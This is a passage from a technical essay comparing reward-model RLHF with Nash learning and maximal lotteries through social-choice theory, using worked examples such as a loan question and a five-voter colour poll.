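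The policy can keep circling like this, but Swamy and colleagues prove that its average over all rounds approaches a maximal lottery if the learning rule has vanishing regret. A rule has vanishing regret if, in the long run, it does about as well per round as the best fixed choice would have. When one option clearly beats all the others, the average approaches that option faster.

The researchers tested the method on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. In one experiment, three groups each ranked three options consistently, but the majority preferences of the combined groups formed a cycle. Self-play came very close to the maximal lottery for a range of group sizes. With a reward model, even one that the researchers kept updating, the policy typically ended up choosing a single option. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and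 the judge's preferences between directions formed a cycle. During training, the robot's final positions traced a full circle. That fits the theory, but the lottery is spread across the training history, so a developer who released the policy from one moment would release only part of it.

When Swamy and colleagues reversed some of the judge's choices at random, self-play did worse than the reward model on some tasks. A reward model averages out such mistakes, whereas their version of self-play used each choice directly. They suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

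### From theory to larger models

Later work on language models has kept parts of this procedure, but often not the parts that lead to the equilibrium. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, a stronger model adds one, and an annotator model scores them all. The developers then pair high-scoring answers with much lower-scoring ones, train on the pairs with a DPO loss, and repeat the process with the new model.

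After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had a length-corrected win rate of 45.3 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4o, up from 31.7 per cent. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8 to 18.4 per cent. These are single runs from 2024, and the results are probably inflated because GPT-4o served as teacher, annotator and judge. In a separate set of runs, three changes each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points. One was leaving out the teacher's answers, so some of the gain comes from the teacher rather than the game.

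Tsai and colleagues say that the theoretical guarantees don't carry over to the practical version. One reason to expect this is that the annotator gives each answer a single number. Such scores can't express a cycle, so the method brings back the restriction that Nash learning was meant to remove.

Other developers compare answers in pairs but keep the opponent fixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that compares each new answer with an "anchor" answer to the same prompt and gives one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The developers found these verdicts more useful than separate scores, which covered only about a quarter of the available range for answers to the same prompt. However, a single anchor is an extreme case of a fixed comparison distribution, so the choice of anchor would determine the result in the loan example.

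*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) comes closer to self-play. In one version of its training, a judge model compares each sampled answer with all the other samples for the same prompt, and the average result is the reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar win rate as a baseline for training models to write research reports. *IRPM* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. With 8 answers there are 28 pairs, and with 16 there are 120. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that finding an equilibrium is a harder optimisation problem than standard RLHF, and treats this as the trade-off for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption.

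In all of these training runs, the comparisons come from a judge model. The runs show that developers can improve quality with rewards based on win rates, but not that anyone has trained a large model to the equilibrium of a population's conflicting preferences.

### How often majorities cycle

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask how common cycles are. They assume that each person has a strict ranking of the answers and that no majority vote ends in a tie. A reward model can then order every pair as the majority does if and only if there are no cycles. With three answers, a simulation that drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random produced a cycle about 6 per cent of the time.

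Cycles become very likely as the number of answers, n, grows. In the simplest version of the theorem, each annotator draws a ranking uniformly at random. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result also holds under the Luce model, which gives each answer a weight. Annotators fill their rankings from the top, each time choosing among the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to the weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds as n grows.

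A cycle doesn't always lead to a mixed equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of answers, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability shrinks like 1/√n with three annotators and almost like 1/n with a large fixed number of annotators. They conclude that Nash learning is likely to preserve minority preferences where standard RLHF, optimized far enough, settles on a single answer.

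These results are weaker evidence about large populations than they may seem. Under the Luce model, the share of the whole population that ranks a above b is λ(a)/(λ(a) + λ(b)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with r = log λ. If no two weights are equal, the population has no cycles, the answer with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner, and a reward model can fit every win rate exactly. When all rankings are equally likely, the population splits evenly on every pair. The cycles in the theorem arise because a panel of fixed size judges more and more answers, and chance decides many of the close votes. A developer with a small panel should expect such cycles, but a mixed equilibrium would then partly reflect who happened to be on the panel.

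The loan example has a different kind of cycle, which would remain if a million people voted in the same proportions. How often such cycles occur depends on how people's preferences are related. There can be no majority cycle if the answers lie along a line, as they do from lending nothing to lending everything, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own favourite. The loan example has a cycle only because 15 people ranked the middle option last.

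Few measurements of majority cycles exist. Liu and colleagues cite 2001 work by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence of cycles in real-world data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test for language models, but the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. It also searched every set of three measures and counted a subject if any set produced a cycle, which makes a high count more likely.

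Language models produce cycles too. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found their pairwise judgements to be frequently intransitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests this is because a model may follow different consistent orderings on different occasions, so that its combined choices form a cycle, as a group's can. If such a model acts as the judge in Nash learning, the equilibrium may mix answers because the judge is inconsistent, even where people agree. None of these studies counts majority cycles among people who compare a language model's answers. Counting them would require many people to judge the same answers, but in most preference data each annotator sees only a few.

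### An answer drawn by chance

The argument for a lottery, as in the tenant example, is that choosing any single answer from a cycle would be arbitrary. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider three people whose rankings form a perfect cycle. The Borda scores are tied, so small accidents of training would give one answer a slightly higher reward, and the policy would come to favour it. They think giving each answer equal probability would align better with the group, and they also cite an experiment with colours and theorems that single out maximal lotteries. Swamy and colleagues argue that a lottery can't please everyone all the time, but it avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy.

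This argument is strongest for people who use a model often, or for questions where variety is useful, such as requests for a story. The man with the brother, like the tenant, asks only once, and the draw doesn't depend on what he would prefer. If each of the hundred people asked the question, the maximal lottery would give about 38 on average the answer they rank first and about 38 the answer they rank last. If the model always recommended half a loan, 25 would get their first choice and 15 their last.

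Supporters could reply that half a loan isn't a stable choice, since 60 people would vote to replace it with a refusal, 55 would then vote to replace the refusal with a full loan, and so on. No majority would vote to replace the lottery with any of the three answers, but this doesn't show that people prefer the lottery. The average margin between the lottery and half a loan is 0, so no majority would vote for the lottery over half a loan either.

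Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly than a reward-based policy to changes in the population. In their example, three types of people in nearly equal numbers create a cycle. A tiny change in the numbers switches the reward-based policy entirely from one answer to another but barely changes the equilibrium probabilities. The equilibrium is this stable only while the cycle lasts. If just 51 of the hundred people preferred a full loan to a refusal, with the other majorities unchanged, the lottery would select a full loan 32 per cent of the time. If two of the 51 changed their minds, refusing would become the Condorcet winner and the model would never recommend a full loan.

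An answer's probability can also fall when it gains support. Suppose ten of the people who rank a full loan first, half a loan second and a refusal last move half a loan to the top. Half a loan now beats a full loan by 80 to 20, and its summed win rate rises from 1.10 to 1.20. Yet its probability in the maximal lottery falls from 1/7 to 1/9, while the probability of a refusal, still these ten people's last choice, rises from 4/7 to 2/3. In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a larger margin for half a loan over a full loan makes a refusal more likely.

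The margin game also assumes that people judge a lottery by averaging over its possible results. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, question this with an example about self-driving cars. One driving policy is comfortable and the other is fast, and 60 per cent of people prefer the comfortable one. A majority nevertheless prefers an even mixture of the two to either policy alone, which can't happen if people average. The researchers' explanation is that the mixture is acceptable on both comfort and speed. They report a similar pattern in their study with human participants. People might also dislike a mixture more than either of its parts, for example if they want a model to give the same advice to everyone who asks the same question.

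A developer can sometimes avoid the lottery by adding a better answer. The model could explain the case for each option and ask the man how much he can afford to lose. If 51 of the hundred people preferred this reply to each of the other three, it would be the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium would always choose it. A reward model could still rank half a loan above it, because half a loan would have a Borda score of 0.53 and the new reply 0.51.

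## The five-voter colour poll, where the two targets disagree

A reward model can fail to give a Condorcet winner the highest score even in a much smaller poll than the one about the loan. Maura-Rivero and colleagues imagine five people who rank three colours. Two put red first, green second and blue last. The other three put blue first, red second and green last.

Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always picks it. But the Borda count puts red first, because all five voters prefer red to green. It gives a colour one point each time a voter prefers it to another colour, so red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. The table gives each colour's win rates against the others.

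| | Red | Blue | Green | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Blue | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 6 |
| Green | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 2 |

A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives red a reward of 0.31, blue 0 and green −1.24. These rewards imply that red beats blue 58 per cent of the time, when the true share is 40, so the model ranks the two in the wrong order. They also imply that blue beats green 78 per cent of the time (the true share is 60) and that red beats green 82 per cent (the true share is 100). For each colour the two errors cancel, so its average win rate is correct. Red's average, for example, is 70 per cent in both the model and the poll.

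The reward model mistakenly ranks red above blue because of the comparisons with green. All five voters prefer red to green, so the fit puts red's reward far above green's. Green still wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with blue, so its reward can't be far below blue's, and the fit raises red's reward above blue's to keep the gap between red and green.

How much this matters to a user depends on β. If the reference policy gives the three colours equally often, the trained policy with β = 1 gives red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent. With β = 5, it gives red 82 per cent of the time and blue 18 per cent.

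### Two steps against one

The two targets disagree only on the order of red and blue. Under the Borda count, a colour gains a point for each place it is ranked above another. The two red supporters each rank red two places above blue, which puts red 4 points ahead. The three blue supporters each rank blue one place above red, which cuts that lead to 1, so red beats blue 7 to 6. Majority rule counts each voter's preference once, however many places separate the colours, so blue beats red 3 to 2.

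If a share p of the people are red supporters, red wins the Borda count when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means it needs just over a third of the people. It needs more than half to win under majority rule, so with these two rankings the rules disagree whenever red's share is between a third and half. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) uses the same pattern of rankings in an electorate split 45 to 55. The option in red's position has the smaller share but still wins the Borda count, by 245 points to 210.

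If the policy always says red, two people get their first choice and three get their second. If it always says blue, three get their first choice and two get their last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count generally favours broadly acceptable answers over answers that win particular contests, and marks down answers that divide people. They also report the usual complaint that it rewards blandness. It does not always favour the less divisive answer, however. In the tenant example, after three people changed their minds, the letter won the Borda count although three of the ten ranked it last.

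### The poll as a training run

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained language models on the poll. They started from three copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, without instruction tuning. The prompt contained a question about a favourite colour and the start of the reply, so the model only had to add the name of a colour.

For each of 2,048 comparisons, a program drew two colours at random, then drew a member of the population and recorded which colour that person preferred. The researchers turned one copy of Gemma into a reward model and used its scores to train the second with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained the third with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. They repeated the experiment for three populations.

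| Population | Trained on a reward model | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five voters, all three colours | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five voters, red and blue only | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three voters whose rankings form a perfect cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results agree with the arithmetic. Each pair of colours came up about 680 times, so sampling error moves a win rate of 0.6 by only about 2 percentage points, and the majorities in the data were clear. The reward-trained model's choice of green in the perfect cycle was arbitrary.

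The experiment tests whether training can reach the two targets under nearly ideal conditions. Each run used one prompt, the answers were single words, every pair was equally common, and the simulated voters never made a mistake. The KL penalty was also zero, which matters for the first row because red's lead in the fitted rewards is small. With a moderate penalty, the reward-trained model would have said blue quite often.

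Self-play also had help. Instead of training a preference model, the researchers let the program look up the share of voters in the data who preferred one colour to another, and they counted any word outside the data as losing to a colour. They also filled a tenth of every training batch with the three colour words in equal proportions, so the model kept trying all three. None of this is possible with free-text answers that nobody has compared before, so the runs don't show that self-play would find the majority's favourite among them.

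The paper assumes that a method should return the majority's favourite. The experiment shows which method does so, but it could not show that blue is the better output.

### Taking green away

In the second population, removing green leaves blue with 3 points and red with 2, so the Borda winner changes from red to blue. A reward model fitted to the remaining comparisons scores red 0.41 below blue, whereas one fitted with green included scored red 0.31 above blue. The order flips even though nobody has changed her mind about red and blue, and all five people prefer red to green.

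This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition in Arrow's theorem that the Borda count also violated in the tenant example. Arrow kept the list of options fixed and varied the rankings, but the Borda count violates his version too. If the two red supporters move green from second place to last, blue wins by 8 points to 7, with green still on the list.

The objection matters in practice because the list of answers comes from the developer's sampling. The reward model's ranking of red and blue can change even if green stays on the list. Suppose annotators see red next to blue w times as often as they see either of them next to green. At w = 2, the best fit gives red and blue the same reward, and above that it gives blue the higher reward. So a decision about how often to show each pair, even one made for efficiency, can determine which colour the policy favours. It doesn't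 affect the maximal lottery, provided that the win rates are accurate.

Maskin illustrates the appeal of independence with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40 per cent of voters rank Donald Trump first, John Kasich second and Marco Rubio last; 35 per cent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio last; and 25 per cent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump last. If each voter names one candidate, Trump wins with 40 per cent, even though 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. Rubio spoils the election for Kasich by taking votes that Kasich would otherwise have received. This can't happen under a rule that satisfies independence.

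Maskin argues that green is a different case. Nobody ranks it first, so it takes no first places from blue, and it isn't a spoiler under his definition, which requires some voters to rank the spoiler first. Blue supporters might still object, because blue would have won if green had not been on the list.

### What green's position might reveal

Maskin's main argument for the Borda count is that green's place in a ranking is evidence about preference intensity. The two red supporters put green between red and blue, which suggests that they strongly prefer red to blue. The blue supporters put green below both, so their rankings don't suggest a strong preference for blue over red.

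He makes this precise with an outside observer who can't tell the options apart. The observer assumes that each person has three utilities and that every way of assigning them to the colours is equally likely (in technical terms, the distribution is exchangeable). The gap between red and blue is the full distance between a person's highest and lowest utilities if she ranks green in the middle, but only part of that distance if she ranks green first or last. The expected gap is therefore larger when green is in the middle.

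When green is last, the gap between red and blue is the upper part of the distance between the first and last choices, and when green is first, it is the lower part. The two parts add up to the whole distance, so their average is half of it. If the observer knew only that green wasn't in the middle, she would expect a gap exactly half as large as when it was, which is the Borda count's ratio of two steps to one.

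But in the colour poll, the observer also knows that all three blue supporters rank green last. The gap between blue and red is therefore the upper part of their range, and Maskin says that the observer can't tell whether the upper part is larger or smaller than the lower. Suppose that everyone values their favourite colour at 10 and their least favourite at 0. Blue then has a total of 30. Red has 20 from its own supporters, plus the value that the other three give it. If they value red at 5 each, red has the higher total, at 35. If they value it at 2 each, red has only 26. The rankings are identical in both cases. The Borda count in effect assumes a value of 5 and selects red, which has the higher total as long as the true value is above 3⅓.

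One person's 10 also may not be worth as much as another's. Maskin notes that the Borda count lets one person's two-place preference cancel two people's one-place preferences in the other direction. None of the conditions in his theorem is explicitly about comparing people, and he describes the comparison as emerging from all the conditions together.

The assumption that the observer can't tell the options apart is easier to defend for a voting rule than for a particular poll. Maskin argues that a society chooses its rule before it knows which options will come up. Developers also choose a training method before they know the prompts, but they know something about how the answers will arise because they sample them from models, often from the same model. If green were almost the same answer as red, the red supporters would rank it second because of the resemblance, and its position wouldn't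 show how much they dislike blue.

Maskin proposes a weaker version of independence that lets the options ranked in between matter, and the Borda count meets it. Majority rule does too, so the condition allows a rule to take account of intensity but doesn't require it. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method that meets both this condition and several milder ones. The result depends on the milder conditions too. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) examines which other rules are possible when independence is relaxed, and Maskin cites a rule of Gendler's for three options that breaks only one of the milder conditions. That rule also ranks red above blue in the colour poll.

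Saari goes further and blames independence for the trouble in Arrow's theorem. In *Selecting a voting method* (Saari, 2022), he argues that the condition admits only rules that decide each pair separately, and that such rules discard information about the whole. In his example, 30 voters rank six candidates, Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine and Fred. Ten voters rank them in that alphabetical order. Another ten use the same order but put Ann last. The remaining ten rank Connie, Deanna, Elaine and Fred first, in that order, followed by Ann and then Barb.

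Suppose the group votes on two candidates at a time and keeps the winner. Deanna beats Elaine, Connie beats Deanna, Barb beats Connie, Ann beats Barb, and Fred beats Ann by 20 votes to 10. Fred is elected, although everyone prefers Connie, Deanna and Elaine to him. The Borda count gives Connie 120 points and Fred 30.

The maximal lottery avoids this mistake. It uses all the pairwise comparisons at once, and gives Ann, Barb and Connie a third of the probability each and Fred none. So the example is a stronger objection to a series of separate votes than to Nash learning. Saari could still object that the lottery selects Ann a third of the time, even though 20 of the 30 voters rank her last or second to last and every voter ranks Connie in the top three.

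The colour poll has the same structure on a smaller scale. Red loses to blue by one vote, but against green, red gets five votes and blue only three. The Borda count adds these results together, so red wins. The maximal lottery picks blue because blue wins both of its contests, and the size of the other victories makes no difference. Saari regards that as lost information, but someone who thinks opinions of green are irrelevant to a choice between red and blue would not consider it a loss.

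Maskin mentions the view that preference intensity has no place in political elections, but adds that it is central to much of welfare economics. Preference training could be compared to either. A developer who thinks of annotators as voters with equal rights has a reason to count every preference once. If the aim is to make answers as useful as possible, it is hard to ignore evidence of how much people care, even evidence as indirect as where they rank green.

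### Whether the equilibrium is independent

Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that maximal lotteries satisfy independence, and they cite their second population as confirmation, since self-play gave blue with or without green. But that result was guaranteed, because an option that beats every other still does so after one of the others is removed, so the maximal lottery still selects it.

The claim, in its ordinary meaning, fails when there is no Condorcet winner. In the loan example, the lottery recommended a refusal four times as often as half a loan. If we drop the option of lending everything, a refusal beats half a loan by 60 to 40 and the lottery always recommends refusing, even though all hundred people still rank those two options as they did before. The same would happen with the perfect cycle in the experiment's third population. Removing any one colour leaves two that used to be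 equally likely, and the lottery would then always pick the one that two of the three voters prefer.

The equilibrium also fails Arrow's version of independence, in which the list of colours stays fixed. Suppose one of the three blue supporters now ranks green first, blue second and red last. She and the other two still prefer blue to red, but green now beats blue by three votes to two, which creates a cycle. The lottery now picks blue 60 per cent of the time, red 20 per cent and green 20 per cent. Red's probability has risen from zero to 20 per cent because one voter changed her opinion of green.

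The claim is correct in a more technical sense. Maura-Rivero and colleagues rely on a theorem that Brandl and Brandt published in 2020, in which people compare lotteries and not just single options. In their version of independence, the collective preference between two lotteries over red and blue depends only on people's preferences over such lotteries. Average margins have this property. Whatever happens to green, a majority of three to two still prefers blue to red, and the average margin between any two lotteries over red and blue stays the same. But including lotteries that contain green can change whether a lottery over red and blue is unbeaten, and the probabilities in the policy depend on that.

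Some researchers also use the name for a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to stay the same whatever else is available. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mention it to explain why other work describes RLHF as satisfying independence. A policy trained on fixed rewards meets this condition. With β = 5 and a reference policy that picks each colour equally often, it picks red 4.6 times as often as blue, and the ratio stays at 4.6 if a developer blocks green. The ratio reverses only if the developer refits the rewards without green. The maximal lottery violates Luce's condition in the loan example.

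A developer who chooses Nash learning so that the result won't depend on which other answers are on the list therefore gets this when there is a Condorcet winner, but not in a cycle, where both targets depend on those answers.

### Ranking red last

Under the Borda count, the blue supporters can make blue win instead of red by claiming to prefer green to red. If all three rank blue first, green second and red last, blue gets 6 points, green 5 and red 4. Blue also wins if only two of them do this, and if only one does, blue and red tie.

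In preference training, people compare two options at a time instead of submitting rankings, but the lie is no harder to tell. A blue supporter picks green over red and answers every other comparison honestly. If all three blue supporters do this, red's win rate against green falls from 1 to 0.4, and the reward model gives blue a reward 0.54 higher than red's.

Here the blue supporters exploit the feature that Maskin defends. If green's position counts as evidence of how strongly a voter feels, a voter can claim strong feelings by moving green. The false rankings look exactly like those of three people who really can't stand red. Maskin accepts that people sometimes have a reason to misreport rankings, but thinks the problem would be much worse if they stated their utilities directly, because they could then gain by exaggerating even with only two options. When voters rank only red and blue,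 nobody in the poll gains by lying.

The lie can also backfire. The red supporters already rank blue last, so they can't lower it further, but they can retaliate by ranking green first. If both do this while the other three keep lying, green wins with 7 points, blue has 6 and red has 2. The reward model would then favour green, even though all five people actually prefer red to green.

Under the maximal lottery, nobody in this poll has a reason to lie. The blue supporters already get their favourite, and the red supporters already vote against blue in both of its contests, so they can't weaken it further. This advantage is real but not general, since a lie succeeded under both targets in the tenant example. Saari cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which people can manipulate any reasonable voting rule when there are three or more options. He also reports finding that, among methods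 that award points by rank, the Borda count offers the fewest opportunities for successful manipulation because its steps are equal. That comparison doesn't include majority rule or lotteries.

Whether annotators would lie is a separate question. An and Du say that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, which makes collecting data a problem of designing the right incentives. A paid annotator who sees one pair at a time may not know what other answers exist, and may not care which one wins. Users who rate a public assistant's answers about a political party or a war could well care, and could coordinate their ratings.

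Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what would be lost by completely removing annotators' incentive to misreport. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. The researchers construct a case where one of these methods, which aims to maximise average utility, lets a single strategic annotator make the policy almost as bad as it can be. Each answer in their model has several features, and the annotator pretends to care enormously about one that matters to nobody.

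In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule, so that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. By that theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person, whose choice everyone else may hate, or always choose from the same two options, which may both be nearly worthless.

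Choosing at random doesn't get around this bound. Random dictatorship draws one of the five people at random and gives her favourite colour. The policy would output blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40, and nobody could gain by lying. But suppose five people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and nothing to the rest, and a sixth colour is worth 0.99 to all of them. The draw never selects the sixth colour, so average utility is 0.2 when it could have been 0.99.

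Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates a separate reward function for each annotator, takes the median of the estimates for each feature, and chooses cautiously where there is little data. An annotator whose estimate is already above the median can't move the median by exaggerating further. With enough annotators and data, the policy approaches the best one, provided the available policies can vary each feature independently. The method also requires a record of who made each choice, whereas the standard reward model learns from everyone's choices together.

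## What each target adds up across people

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up how much each person gains from it. The Borda count produces such a sum if its points stand for utilities. In the colour poll, two people rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green, so the totals are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Red therefore has the highest total utility if each person's utilities fall in equal steps and the difference in utility between first and last choice is the same for everyone.

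The maximal lottery uses the same votes but doesn't assign points. If each person gives +1 to the colour she prefers in each pair and −1 to the other, the five people's totals are the net votes for each row against each column.

| | Red | Blue | Green | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | −1 | +5 | 4 |
| Blue | +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| Green | −5 | −1 | 0 | −6 |

Each row total is 10 less than twice the colour's Borda points, so both rank the colours in the same order. The Borda count selects red, which has the highest row total, and the maximal lottery selects blue, the only colour whose row has no negative entry. Both rules count every person once in every entry and differ only in how they combine the entries.

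### A utility for each pair

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the standard theory of choice under risk in the 1940s. In this theory, a person has one utility u(x) for each option x and judges a lottery by its average utility. The strength of her preference for a over b is u(a) − u(b), so preferences add up along a ranking. If she prefers red to green by 1 and green to blue by 1, she must prefer red to blue by 2.

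In 1982 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed a more general theory, in which a person has a number φ(a,b) for each pair of options. The number is positive if she prefers a to b. Her preference for b over a has the same size and the opposite sign, which makes φ skew-symmetric. To compare two lotteries p and q, she averages over all the pairs of results that they could produce:

φ(p,q) = Σ p(a) · q(b) · φ(a,b).

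This makes φ bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two lotteries. The theory's full name is skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Ordinary utilities are the special case φ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b). In general, φ(a,c) need not equal φ(a,b) + φ(b,c), so a person may have φ = 1 for red over green, green over blue and red over blue.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, use this theory to define what it means for a lottery p to maximise welfare. The condition is

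Σ φᵢ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q, with the sum over all people i.

If people have ordinary utilities, the lotteries that meet this condition are those with the highest total expected utility. If a developer knows only people's rankings, the paper sets φ to +1 when a person prefers a to b, −1 when she prefers b and 0 when she is indifferent. The sum for two answers is then the net vote between them, as in the table. The lotteries that maximise welfare are then exactly the maximal lotteries, so the equilibrium maximises a sum across people to which each person contributes one unit for every pair where she has a preference.

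That unit is hard to read as an amount of benefit, because no ordinary utilities can make red better than green by 1, green better than blue by 1, and red better than blue by only 1. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, note a single exception, a person who sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each class. If everyone does this, the most widely accepted answer wins under both rules, provided that the Borda count treats indifference as half a win. A developer whose annotators only marked each answer as good or bad would therefore have no reason to prefer one target to the other on these grounds.

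For everyone else, the +1s and −1s imply that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better result, however much better it is. In the loan example, 45 people in a hundred rank refusing first, half a loan second and a full loan last. On this account, they would all prefer a lottery with a two-in-three chance of refusal and a one-in-three chance of a full loan to half a loan for certain. If refusing is worth 10 to one of them, half a loan 9 and a full loan 0, the lottery is worth only 6.7 on average. Brandl and Brandt cite a large experiment, published by Butler and Pogrebna in 2018, that found significant evidence that people do compare lotteries this way. But in the study of driving policies by Bhatia and colleagues, a majority preferred a mixture to both of its parts, which doesn't fit this account either.

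Brandl and Brandt call the resulting rule pairwise utilitarianism and explain it with a procedure that resembles a step of Nash learning. A person drawn at random compares two answers, one drawn from each of two policies, and says which she prefers. The group prefers the policy whose answers are more likely to win.

### Unbeaten, but not at the top of a ranking

A fixed reward model gives every policy an average reward, so a developer can rank any number of policies, including poor ones. Pairwise utilitarianism assigns numbers only to pairs of policies. The maximal lottery is a maximum only in the sense that no other lottery beats it, and the remaining policies may have no order. In the loan example, the sum across people reproduces the majority cycle. Brandl and Brandt still use the term social welfare function, but they let the collective preference contain cycles, whereas Arrow required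 a ranking.

With four or more options, even one person's preferences between lotteries can form a cycle. Suppose someone ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst, and prefers whichever choice is more likely to give her the better result. She prefers c for certain to a lottery that gives d 60 per cent of the time and a otherwise, because c is better than d. She prefers that lottery to a second one, which gives b 60 per cent of the time and d otherwise, because the first gives the better result 40 per cent of the time and the worse one 36 per cent. But she prefers the second lottery to c, because 60 per cent of the time it gives b, which is better than c.

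A developer could restore a ranking by scoring each policy on its worst average margin against any single answer. For the loan example, this gives the following scores.

| Policy | Worst average margin |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 0 |
| Each answer a third of the time | −0.07 |
| Always refuse | −0.10 |
| Always lend half | −0.20 |
| Always lend all | −0.40 |

The maximal lottery always has the highest score, but the score isn't a sum of people's gains, because each policy faces a different opponent, determined by everyone's preferences together. Ranking policies by score can also contradict a direct comparison. The even mixture scores better than always refusing, yet refusing beats it by an average margin of 0.03. This matters because a KL penalty and imperfect training usually leave a policy some way from the equilibrium, and a developer then has to decide which of two imperfect policies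 is better.

Brandl and Brandt don't regard the missing order as a defect. They think a group needs a best option in every set of options it might face, and they consider it a common fallacy to equate rationality with a ranking free of cycles. A standard objection is the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences keeps paying to swap one option for the next. They answer that this person would choose the unbeaten mixture if she could, and would then not want to swap.

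The main example is a national budget. A hundred delegates vote on four proposals for dividing the money between education, transport, health and the military. Proposal A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 55 to 45, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The unbeaten outcome is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can blend the proposals in these proportions, giving education 25 per cent of the money, transport 26.7, health 30 and the military 18.3. The Borda count would select A alone.

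The theory behind the blend unrealistically assumes that extra money for a department is worth as much when the department already has plenty. Still, every delegate gets some of what she wanted. A language model's mixture doesn't compromise in this way. A policy that refuses half the time and recommends a full loan the other half never recommends half a loan, so each person who asks gets one of the two extremes.

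### Why Arrow's conditions leave out intensity

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries partly because they are the only probabilistic rule that meets the main conditions of Arrow's theorem. This claim rests on a theorem by Brandl and Brandt, who replace Arrow's demand for a ranking with weaker demands. They require the collective preference to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the probabilities doesn't overturn a clear preference, and convex, so that a lottery that is better than two others is also better than any mixture of them. They also add a mild symmetry condition. Continuity and convexity are enough to ensure that when a group chooses among all the lotteries over some list of options, at least one lottery is unbeaten.

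The paper then applies Arrow's conditions, including independence, to lotteries. If everybody finds one lottery at least as good as another and somebody finds it better, the group must prefer it. The paper also requires that everyone count equally, which is stronger than Arrow's ban on a dictator. With at least five options and a wide enough variety of possible preferences, the only rule that meets these conditions is the unweighted sum of +1s and −1s.

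However, the theorem also requires each person to prefer the lottery that is more likely to give her the better result. If people can have any ordinary utilities and judge lotteries by their average utility, no rule meets the conditions, even if the group's preference is allowed to contain cycles.

An example in the paper shows why. One person values option a at 1 and both b and c at 0. Another values a at 1/3, b at 1 and c at 0. The totals are 4/3 for a and 1 for b, so a utilitarian prefers a. If the first person comes to value b at 1/2, the total for b rises to 3/2 and a utilitarian prefers b. Yet the first person still prefers a to b and ranks lotteries over a and b as she did before. Only her comparisons involving c have changed. She used to be indifferent between b and c, and now finds b as good as an even chance of a or c.

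Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group can't use that comparison with c, which is the only sign of how strongly she feels about a and b. Maskin weakened the condition for the same reason, so that green's place in a ranking could count as evidence. The equilibrium meets Arrow's conditions because it ignores individual intensity, so someone who thinks intensity should matter has little reason to count meeting them as a merit. Brandl and Brandt accept that their form of utilitarianism is restrictive here, and describe it as no more utilitarian than the Borda count or approval voting, in which each person marks the options she accepts, because all three add up scores taken from rankings or approvals. They also point out that the size of each majority affects the lottery when there is a cycle, so intensity still matters at the level of the group.

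The result also depends on the exact form of independence. Brandl and Brandt apply the condition to all the lotteries over some list of options. If they had applied it to every possible range of mixtures, no rule would have passed.

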